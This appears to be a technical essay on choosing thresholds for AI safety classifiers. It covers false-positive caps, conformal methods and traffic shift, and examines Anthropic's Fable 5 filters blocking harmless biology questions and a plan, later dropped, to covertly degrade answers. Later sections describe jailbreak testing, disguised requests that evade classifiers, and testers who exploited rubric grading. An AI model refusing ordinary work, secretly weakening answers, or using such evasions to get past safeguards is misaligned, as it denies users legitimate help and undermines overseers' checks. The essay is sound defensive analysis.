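Taken at face value, the rule makes high thresholds look indefensible for catastrophic harm. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.85, the system would send a user a response that had an 80% chance of being usable weapons instructions to avoid a 20% chance of blocking something harmless, which few people would accept.

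But raw scores are rarely calibrated probabilities. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard was among the best guard models at separating safe from unsafe text, yet it made far more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence than their own model did. The rarity of harm matters even more. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, a score of 0.85 from a classifier calibrated on a balanced test set means only about a 0.06% chance of harm. A threshold of 0.85 is then correct if a miss is about 1,760 times as bad as a wrongful block. So an outsider who knows only the threshold can't tell whether the developer cares mostly about convenience or about weapons.

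A developer can choose a threshold without interpreting scores by counting the mistakes at each threshold on representative traffic. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 is worthwhile if a miss is more than 53 times as bad as a wrongful block, and lowering it further to 0.50 is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1,125 times as bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the total harm equals that of 25,200 wrongful blocks at 0.95, 11,000 at 0.85 and 12,000 at 0.50, so 0.85 is the best of the three. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, 0.50 is clearly the best, and an even lower threshold might be better.

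Nobody knows how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful block. Most people who get a dangerous answer will never act on it, and most who try will fail. Suppose a successful attack is a billion times as bad as a wrongful block. The average miss is then 100 times as bad as a wrongful block if one miss in ten million leads to an attack, and 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 does. Two experts who agree on how bad an attack would be could therefore choose different thresholds from the table, and there is very little data to settle which of them is right.

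The rule also treats every miss as a separate loss, while a long process may need many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which someone has to complete a series of steps. They assume a 95% chance of success at a step where the person has a fully detailed answer, and 50% where the answer has half the detail. Each step where the answer loses half its detail therefore cuts the chance of finishing the whole process by nearly half. In this model, a miss does more harm when the system has also missed the other steps. Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is only an illustration, and real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult.

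I would not expect anyone to calculate a threshold from such guesses, but the rule is a useful check in the other direction.

 
A developer can work out the cost ratio that a threshold implies and ask whether it seems defensible.

### Capping false positives

The usual alternative is to cap the share of legitimate texts that may be wrongly blocked, then catch as many dangerous ones as possible within that cap. With a cap of 0.1%, the developer in the example would choose a threshold of 0.85. Finding the threshold requires only legitimate texts. For instance, the developer can score 10,000 of them and set the threshold so that only ten score above it.

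Sharma and colleagues did this for their 2025 chemical-weapons system, which had one threshold for the input classifier and another for the output classifier. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while meeting three limits:

| Test set | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|
| **WildChat, conversations with several turns** | 0.5% more than without classifiers |
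| **WildChat, single questions** | 5% in total |
| **OR-Bench** | 5% more than without classifiers |

OR-Bench is a public set of prompts for measuring excessive refusals. Two of the limits apply only to the false positives that the classifiers add, because the guarded model already refuses some harmless requests by itself. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, the finished system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

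For their 2026 comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues used a single, stricter setting, a flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Capping the flag rate is convenient because nobody has to label the flagged conversations. It is also slightly stricter than capping false positives, because any harmful conversations flagged in the sample count toward the cap too. On real traffic, both the pair of input and output classifiers and the exchange classifier stayed below 0.1%.

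A classifier that produces few distinct scores has few useful thresholds, so raising the cap on false positives may not change the results. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), Bista, Jadhav and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how likely emails were to be phishing or spam, and it returned only 11 different scores. When they raised the cap from 1% to 5%, their method still caught 87.5% of the unwanted emails and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the legitimate ones, because the next available threshold would have pushed false positives above 5%.

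Capping false positives is easier to explain than weighing a catastrophe against an inconvenience, but the developer still has to judge how bad each kind of error is. A developer who stops at 0.1% in the example has decided that catching eight more harmful exchanges isn't worth 9,000 wrongful blocks. The cap also doesn't limit misses. If a new attack technique makes the classifier miss half of all harmful exchanges, the false positive rate can stay the same.

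### Moving along the curve and improving it

A developer who finds 1,000 wrongful blocks too many can raise the threshold to 0.95 and accept 15 more misses. This moves the system along the same trade-off curve. Better training data or a larger classifier can instead improve the curve, so that the system misses fewer dangerous instructions at the same false positive rate.

Anthropic's 2025 work includes a large change of this second kind. Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in the prototype that outside testers attacked, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. An improved successor refused about 1.74%. When the researchers replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts, fewer attacks succeeded against the successor than against the prototype.

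Higher thresholds alone would have reduced refusals, but they couldn't also have stopped more attacks. Besides resetting the thresholds, the researchers had expanded the rules for harmless content and altered training examples in more ways. Some of the drop in refusals from 44% probably came from the new thresholds, but the published results don't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

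The replay also favours the successor, because the testers had adapted their prompts to the prototype's weaknesses and never had a chance to look for the successor's. An appendix to the same paper claims only that the successor was as robust as the prototype. Equal robustness would still be a great improvement, because the successor refused about one twenty-fifth as much traffic. The 1.74% figure is for a classifier covering CBRN weapons in general, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone.

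Comparing systems at the same flag rate shows more clearly whether one has a better curve. When both systems were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the exchange classifier had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attack attempt as the input and output classifiers. Neither system could gain by blocking more, so the difference suggests that the exchange classifier is better, although there were only 15 such vulnerabilities in total.

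A change that improves a detector on average can still make some attacks easier. Several of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested compare a prompt with a stored set of safe and unsafe examples. Changing those examples to catch more attacks of one type sometimes let more attacks of another type through.

### Different thresholds for different harms

A developer may want to block possible chemical-weapons instructions on slight suspicion but block shoplifting advice only when the classifier is nearly certain. The cost rule also gives weapons a lower threshold. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block for weapons and 20 times as bad for minor crime, the thresholds for calibrated scores are about 0.001 and 0.05. Using separate thresholds requires a classifier that scores each kind of harm separately.

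Even a developer who wants the same false positive rate in every domain may need different thresholds. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a test of an activation-based detector across 20 domains. The researchers set a threshold to give 5% false positives in one domain, then applied it in the others. The median false positive rate was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was at least 26% to 31%. The detector still ranked texts almost as well in a new domain as in its own, so most of the problem was the threshold.

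When each classifier has its own cap on wrongful blocks, the caps add up. If ten classifiers each flag 0.1% of legitimate traffic and never flag the same exchange, together they flag 1%. A developer who adds a new category therefore has to tighten the other caps or accept more wrongful blocks. Rare categories also have few examples for setting a threshold, so the developer may have to combine those categories.

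### When traffic changes

A threshold that keeps the false positive rate within a cap on one set of texts can produce a much higher rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a collection of carefully written instructions, and then tried them on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on which language model it monitored. On Llama 2, it caught an average of 96.5% of attacks but also flagged 23.6% of the harmless prompts. These detectors check prompts, but an output classifier can have the same problem if its developer tests it only on carefully written examples.

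Resetting the threshold on the new traffic solves the problem if the scores have only shifted. For example, if a new version of the guarded model writes longer answers and every answer scores 0.1 higher than before, raising the threshold by 0.1 restores the old results. If the classifier instead starts to score ordinary chemistry higher than weapons instructions, no threshold will separate them, and the developer has to retrain the classifier. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) makes this distinction for systems that screen images together with text. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark produced rates of up to 79.5% on another.

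A developer may not notice either problem, because a live system gives no sign of which decisions were wrong. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without any error message, and that correct labels may arrive days or weeks later, if at all.

Scores can give an earlier warning. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample from before deployment. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each group at or below that score and raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares passes a limit. If 99% of the old scores are at or below 0.5 but only 90% of the recent ones are, the difference at 0.5 is nine percentage points.

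With 100 recent scores, the monitor detected 86.8% of changes, after an average of about 40 exchanges. This was a fairly easy test because the original text was harmless and most of the new text was harmful. On more varied traffic, similar to what a real service receives, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong reset the alarm limit on representative text. An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. A wave of attacks and a chemistry exam could both raise the scores, so someone still has to read and label some of the exchanges.

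A new version of the classifier also needs a new threshold. Bista and colleagues recommend calculating it from fresh legitimate examples before the version goes into use. For an output classifier, replacing the model it guards is also a good reason to recalculate the threshold in the same way, since the new model's answers may differ from the old model's.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

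A threshold that meets a 1% cap on false positives in a sample of legitimate texts may slightly exceed that cap on new legitimate texts from the same source. Conformal methods adjust the threshold for the sample size so that the expected false positive rate stays within the cap.

To limit false positives, the developer scores n legitimate texts and counts how many score at least as high as the new one. If that number is k, the system calculates:

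$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}$$

The system blocks a response if p is no greater than the cap. Suppose the developer has 999 legitimate texts and a cap of 1%. If four of them score at least as high as a new response, p is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%, counting the new response itself, and the system blocks it. If 30 do, p is 3.1% and the user gets the response. p measures how unusual the score would be for a legitimate response, not the chance that the response is harmful.

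The guarantee holds because a new legitimate response from the same source as the other 999 is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest. This reasoning uses only the order of the scores, so the guarantee also holds for uncalibrated classifiers. According to *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), poor calibration can still push the threshold to an extreme value, where small samples make it less stable.

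In the phishing experiment, Bista and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. With Claude's scores, an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data gave 4.0% false positives and caught 93.8% of unwanted emails, while the conformal threshold gave 0.8% and caught 87.5%. With GPT-4o's scores, the conformal threshold reduced the share caught from 88.7% to 56.4%, which is too low to be useful. The conformal method can choose a threshold with fewer false positives, but it can't improve the underlying trade-off between false positives and detection. The two methods gave nearly the same result for BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained for the task and that produced over a thousand different scores.

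Small samples limit how strict a cap can be. The lowest possible p is 1 / (n + 1), so under a 1% cap the system can't block anything unless the developer has at least 99 legitimate texts. A 0.1% cap requires at least 999. Bista and colleagues recommend 1,000 or more even for a 1% cap, because the actual false positive rate varied widely between samples of 100.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the approach to other kinds of error, including misses. For an output classifier, the developer would collect n harmful responses and choose the highest threshold t that satisfies:

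$$\frac{m(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

m(t) is the number of harmful responses that the classifier misses at threshold t, and α is the cap on the miss rate. With 100 harmful responses and a cap of 5%, the classifier may miss at most four, not five. In the invented table, the threshold would then fall somewhere between 0.50 and 0.85. If the developer also wanted to keep false positives at 0.1%, no threshold would meet both limits, and the developer would need a better classifier.

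*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies this to actions that language models take with software tools. Each kind of data in an action gets its own threshold and cap, except that kinds that can't support a guarantee on their own share a threshold with other high-risk kinds. A developer could treat categories of harmful instructions the same way.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so the error at a particular threshold can still exceed the cap. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on medical images with a cap of 10% on the share of abnormal tissue missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%. The method also requires an error that never falls as the system becomes more lenient. The miss rate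 meets this condition, but the share of flags that are wrong doesn't, because it can rise or fall as the threshold moves. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a variant, Learn-Then-Test, that avoids the requirement by testing each candidate threshold separately with a margin for error.

All these guarantees also assume, in their basic form, that future data resemble the data used to set the threshold. Bista and colleagues set a threshold to flag at most 1% of the legitimate emails in one collection, but when they applied it to another collection, BERT's false positive rate rose to 2.1%. One possible remedy is to give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new traffic. When Leong tried this, the weighting failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. Simplifying the data first helped on the one type of change where he measured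 the effect.

For output classifiers, the assumption that future traffic will resemble past traffic is more plausible for false positives than for misses. Students and chemists don't choose their questions to defeat the threshold, so last month's legitimate traffic is a reasonable guide to next month's. Attackers change their requests when the system blocks them, so a guarantee of at most 5% misses on last year's jailbreaks does not cover new attacks.

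## Legitimate users who are blocked, and what happens after a flag

A cap on false positives limits how many legitimate exchanges a system blocks in total, but a few users can still get most of the blocks. A chemical-weapons classifier makes mistakes more often on chemistry than on emails or recipes, so it blocks chemists far more often than the average user. The harm also depends on what the system does after a flag. A user who is refused gets no answer, but some systems instead pass the question to a weaker model that answers it.

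### False positives by subject

Sharma and colleagues measured an average rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on Claude.ai traffic, but their chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked chemistry questions much more often. MMLU and GPQA, in the table, are public sets of exam questions. Their chemistry questions are at school and college level in MMLU and at graduate level in GPQA.

| Text | Effect of the classifiers |
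|---|---|
| **All Claude.ai traffic** | 0.38 points more refusals |
| **Users' chemistry queries** | 3.4 points more refusals |
| **MMLU chemistry questions** | 1.50% flagged |
| **GPQA chemistry questions** | 26.05% flagged |

The increase in refusals for users' chemistry queries is about nine times the average increase. If a chemist asks 20 questions a day and each has an independent 3.4% chance of an extra refusal, the chance of at least one in a day is about 50%. For someone who asks 20 questions on other topics, with the average rate of extra refusals, it is about 7%.

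Hardly any of these exam questions could help someone make a weapon, so nearly all of the flags must be mistakes, though most people don't ask a chatbot exam questions. The difference between the two exams suggests that false positives become more common as the chemistry gets more advanced. If so, the scientists who could benefit most from an advanced model are also the most likely to be blocked.

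Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers blocked fewer legitimate requests while stopping as many attacks. A developer can therefore spend more on compute to avoid wrongly blocking some chemists.

The harmless prompts in over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench look more dangerous than most real prompts, so a high refusal rate on them doesn't mean that a filter turns away many users. This is probably why Sharma and colleagues set a looser limit for OR-Bench than for multi-turn WildChat conversations. But a filter could do well on both of these sets and still block too many legitimate questions from chemists, because neither set focuses on advanced chemistry. A developer who wants to know how a filter affects a profession has to test it on that profession's ordinary questions.

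### Rates on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues report the share of production traffic that each of their four successive systems flagged. The last column gives each share as flags per million exchanges.

| System | Share flagged | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|
| **Input and output classifiers** | 0.073% | 730 |
| **Exchange classifier** | 0.038% | 380 |
| **Cascade of two language models** | 0.036% | 360 |
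| **Probe, then a language model** | 0.050% | 500 |

The newest system flagged about 39% more traffic than the cascade before it. A flag rate includes both correct flags and false positives, so the system may have caught more attacks or made more mistakes. The rates alone don't show which, but they do show that false positives made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. Most of that improvement came before any of the new designs, when the rebuilt pair of input and output classifiers reached 0.073%. This was probably in large part because the researchers had set the pair's thresholds more strictly.

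None of the four rates is broken down by subject. That matters most for the newest system, because its probe tends to flag harmless science, and an average over all users can't show how many of those errors remain after the second stage.

### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted organizations because of its skill at hacking and biology. Fable's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice.

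In its launch announcement, Anthropic says that less than 5% of sessions on average include such a fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic above, because it is a percentage of sessions. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags were spread evenly, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. This is consistent with the 5% figure. If 3% of sessions are about biology and all of them fall back, while 1% of the others do, the average is about 4%. A biologist would then almost never get an answer from Fable, even though a programmer would seldom notice the filters.

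Biologists noticed the blocking at once. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes a screenshot in which Fable declined the request "Tell me about mitochondria." Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, said the model refused everything he typed, even the word "hello". He suspected the cause was his chat history, which included biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer.

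People post screenshots of the strangest failures, so these stories are poor evidence of how often such blocks occurred. They do show that the term "false positive" is ambiguous. Anthropic had arranged for most biology requests to fall back, so a classifier that flagged a question about mitochondria may have been working as intended. An excerpt from Anthropic's documentation for a later version defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, a company could lower its false positive rate by deciding to block more subjects. Users care whether their request was harmless, and in discussing the blocked biology questions, Anthropic's August post uses the term to mean harmless requests that were blocked.

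Anthropic said it filtered so broadly because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who might want help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real laboratory science. For years it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and it was no longer sure that this was enough. The August post adds that helpful and harmful research can look alike. For example, developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

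According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary filter, because programmers got a better model sooner and biologists could still use Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already released. The defence is weaker when applied to people who got no useful answer at all, and it weakens further the longer the filter lasts.

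Anthropic disabled both models soon after launch, following a US export control order on 12 June. It restored access to Fable for some users around 1 July, and the same complaints returned. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that users couldn't get Fable to explain how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly or list open questions in cancer research. The notice they saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a short news summary, mentions stricter coding filters that could also catch ordinary debugging, but gives no rate for such errors.

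### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 7 August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now expect far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

If nearly every biology query fell back to a weaker model in June, an 85% reduction would leave roughly 15% of the same queries falling back in August. The remaining 15% are mostly professional questions, so the update helped students and patients much more than toxicologists. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

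In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. But in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, it described the 85% as a reduction in flags on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. If the narrower description is right, total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85%.

With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity filters also intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change. Anthropic now lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though it still reroutes requests to write exploits, programs that take advantage of them. A classifier that has less to block will flag less even if it is no more accurate. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable, and Fable 5.1's filters were still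 more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives no false positive rate for Fable 5.2, the latest version, but benchmark scores offer an indirect measure because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. However, the gap is only 0.7 points, and Anthropic reported a standard error of about four points for the previous version on this benchmark.

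The filters lowered scores more on a programming benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Neither comparison gives much evidence about how the filters affect biologists, because a programming test includes few or no questions like theirs.

### What a flag can trigger

Fable's rerouting is one of several possible responses to a flag. These responses differ in how much they hinder legitimate users and how much protection they give.

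| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | No answer | The user can ask again in other words |
| **Cut the stream** | Part of an answer | The user keeps what has already appeared |
| **Switch to a weaker model** | A worse answer | The weaker model may still help an attacker |
| **Send to a human reviewer** | Some loss of privacy | The harm may come before the review |
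| **Suspend the account** | Loss of the whole service | An attacker may have other accounts |
| **Offer verified access** | An application and a wait | A verified user can still misuse the model |

A milder response to a flag makes each false positive less harmful, so the developer can accept more of them and set a lower threshold. The invented example in the last section counted a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A threshold of 0.85 gave 10 misses and 1,000 wrongful refusals, which together were as bad as 11,000 wrongful refusals. That was slightly better than a threshold of 0.50, which gave two misses and 10,000 wrongful refusals, equivalent to 12,000.

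Suppose the system reroutes instead of refusing, and a worse answer is only a tenth as bad for a legitimate user as no answer. The total falls to 10,100 at a threshold of 0.85 and to 3,000 at 0.50. The lower threshold is now much better, even though it affects ten times as many legitimate users.

This calculation assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker no useful help. If it gives 5% as much harmful help as the stronger model, the 98 rerouted harmful exchanges add 4,900 to the total at a threshold of 0.50, bringing it to 7,900, and rerouting is still better than refusing. At 10%, the total is 12,800, and refusing at a threshold of 0.85 is better. The two options are equal at about 8%. A developer should therefore choose a fallback model that is much less dangerous in the subject concerned, though it can be nearly as good at everything else.

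The developer can also combine the two responses by rerouting a request on slight suspicion and refusing it when the evidence is strong. Fable appears to work this way, since Anthropic has long blocked a narrow set of weapons questions on its earlier models too.

Rerouting can be more disruptive when a model works through a long task by itself, because one flagged step can spoil the rest of the task. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models operate a computer, it scored the model zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. Users who rely on such automation might reasonably consider a false positive mid-task almost as bad as a refusal.

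Human review doesn't have to interrupt the user, so a developer can send reviewers cases that are too uncertain to block. Reviewers' time limits how many cases they can check. A service that flags 0.05% of 100 million daily exchanges would produce 50,000 flags a day. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 500 reviewers working eight hours a day. Review therefore works best on a small selection of flags, such as repeated ones from the same account.

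Suspending an account harms an innocent user more than any other response, so it needs the strongest evidence. A count of flags is not enough, because frequent users accumulate wrongful ones. A chemist who asks 1,000 chemistry questions a year, with a 3.4% chance of a wrongful flag on each, will get about 34 flags. A rule that suspended accounts after three flags would remove nearly every busy chemist. Repeated flags on one person also often have the same innocent cause, which makes them much weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if the classifier's errors were independent.

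If a developer has verified that a user works at a real laboratory, a dangerous-looking question from that user is more likely to be legitimate, so the classifier's threshold can be higher. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, though the other safeguards still apply to them. A similar program covers cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. It concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

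### Objections and replies

One objection is about privacy. A live classifier can score an exchange without storing it, but a developer has to keep conversations to find attacks spread over many requests. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. This was a problem for businesses whose contracts had promised that Anthropic would store nothing.

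Anthropic first replied that it would not train models on the stored text, would log every time an employee read it and would delete almost all of it after 30 days. It also argued that the data would help it find and reduce false positives. It then responded with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the text in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. This answers most of the objection for large companies, though it means the user's employer is normally the first to review suspicious use. The system doesn't help individual subscribers, and 30-day storage is still the default for Mythos 5.2.

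Hidden interventions caused more anger than visible ones. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5's answers worse for users who seemed to be developing a frontier language model, without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Critics said academics could no longer test the model reliably, because a bad result might come from a hidden filter. A day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to switch such users to Opus 4.8 openly.

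The biology and cybersecurity fallbacks were visible from the start, so users could tell when a filter had acted and complain, and the developer could use their complaints to correct the filter. When an answer is silently weakened, the user may think the model is bad at the subject. Secrecy denies attackers some information, but that advantage seems too small to justify misleading everyone else.

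Anthropic has been less open about the size of the problem. It publishes reductions of 85% and 60% but not the rates they started from or how they vary by profession. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that customers depend on a control they don't operate. A hospital or software company that wants to know how often the filters will interrupt its staff has to measure this itself.

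Unequal access is the hardest objection to answer. Unutmaz called it a "nightmare scenario" that one company could decide which questions people may ask. Verification helps established institutions most, because they already have the compliance staff and security controls that developers look for. Independent researchers, small companies and students are less likely to qualify. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad.

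Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 and reported that parts of their work went about ten times faster, while Fable was sending most outside biologists to an older model. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, says the company now runs a physical laboratory and plans its own drug programs. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to check who gets access and why, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic designed the filters to hold back competitors.

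Critics also doubt that the danger is great enough to justify the restrictions. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence of competence in biology. The biologist fears that regulators will impose filters like Fable's on every new model and slow the search for treatments. Anthropic said in September that it had found cases where its systems could have been used to help develop biological weapons, but Reuters reported some skepticism about this claim.

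Neither side can reliably estimate the risk, so they are unlikely to agree on how many blocked biologists are acceptable. They could agree more easily on what developers should publish. If developers reported fallback rates by profession, how many people applied for verified access, and how long they waited, outsiders could at least see how much legitimate research the filters were delaying.

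## Measuring missed harm on fixed test sets

Researchers usually estimate how much harm a classifier misses by running a fixed set of attack prompts through the guarded model and counting the successful ones. They first have to decide what counts as a success. A response can get past the classifier and discuss a forbidden subject without helping anyone, because it is vague, wrong or no more detailed than a textbook.

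Early studies ignored this problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that they often counted any response that didn't start with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Other studies used moderation classifiers as judges, but these can flag an offensive response that doesn't answer the question and miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded.

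Wrong answers are common because attacks that disguise a request from the classifier often make the guarded model less accurate too. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of disguise. Because the two losses differed so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

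### How rubric grading works

Rubric grading scores an answer by how many key points it shares with answers from a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues sample five of this model's answers to each forbidden question. A language model lists the key points of each answer and combines the points that several answers share into one rubric. The researchers then calculate A, the average number of rubric points in the helpful-only model's answers, which is usually about two-thirds of the total.

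Another language model counts the points in each answer to be graded. If the answer is encoded or in another language, a model first rewrites it in plain English. The answer counts as harmful if its points reach a cut-off, which was A/2, rounded up, in the test by outside attackers. The later automated test of the chemical-weapons system used A/4, rounded up, with a minimum of two points.

Suppose the forbidden question is how to bake bread. The rubric has 12 points, including the type of flour, the kneading time, the use of yeast and the oven temperature. The average unguarded answer contains eight of them, so the cut-offs are four and two points.

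| Answer | Points | Harmful at half? | Harmful at a quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A history of bread that mentions yeast** | 1 | No | No |
| **A note with the flour, oven temperature and baking time** | 3 | No | Yes |
| **A full recipe** | 9 | Yes | Yes |

The same classifier therefore appears to miss more with the lower cut-off, and success rates from tests with different cut-offs aren't directly comparable.

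### Anthropic's held-out attacks

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues combined known jailbreak techniques with some they found themselves, and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. They removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

The system with classifiers blocked over 95% of these held-out attempts, while the same model without them refused only 14%, so fewer than 285 attacks succeeded with classifiers and about 4,900 without. No single technique got answers to all ten questions. The trained classifiers also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, when it was prompted to classify the text, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples.

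The margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points if the 5,681 attempts were independent. But they all use the same ten questions and a limited number of techniques, so the result is much less certain for new questions. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the result is too favourable, though probably only slightly, since there were only two thresholds to adjust.

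### What each safeguard added

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from a bounty programme, which paid outside testers to attack the prototype. They used the half-score cut-off and added the safeguards one at a time.

| System | Successful attacks | Per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful-only model** | About 16% | 160 |
| **Model with refusal training** | About 14% | 140 |
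| **Refusal training and input classifier** | 2% | 20 |
| **Refusal training and both classifiers** | 0.5% | 5 |

On these prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against refusal training alone, compared with 86% in the held-out test. This difference is probably mainly due to how the researchers chose the prompts. The held-out set contained only attacks that worked on a helpful-only model, while the replayed sample included the testers' failures. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only about one in six of the replayed prompts. Sharma and colleagues think the testers often changed a question's meaning to get it past the safeguards, so a full answer no longer addressed the original question.

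Refusal training therefore stopped about an eighth of the attacks that could work. The input classifier stopped about 86% of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of those that remained. Since the input classifier came first, these figures don't show how many attacks the output classifier would have stopped alone. It might have caught many of the attacks that the input classifier stopped.

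### Errors in the grading

Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Long answers earned points just for including a lot of technical detail. Some of those points were for general knowledge, and some answers addressed a reworded question that was no longer dangerous.

In the bread example, a long guide to baking cakes might mention the type of flour, the oven temperature, the baking time and how to cool the result. It would get four points and pass the half-score cut-off, although nobody could bake bread from it. Two of the testers' answers had a similar problem. They scored 5 and 8 out of 12, while an unguarded answer to the same question scored 10. The researchers read both and judged them less useful for the harmful task than the unguarded answer.

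In the later chemical-weapons test, another language model therefore checked whether each answer addressed the original question. This reduced the number of harmless answers that the grader marked as harmful.

Rubrics can also miss harm. If every point counts equally, an answer that supplies only the one fact an attacker lacks gets one point and isn't counted as harmful. Because the rubric is drawn from a language model's answers, it measures similarity to those answers rather than correctness. If the unguarded model always gives the wrong oven temperature, an answer that repeats the mistake gets a point, and one that corrects it may not.

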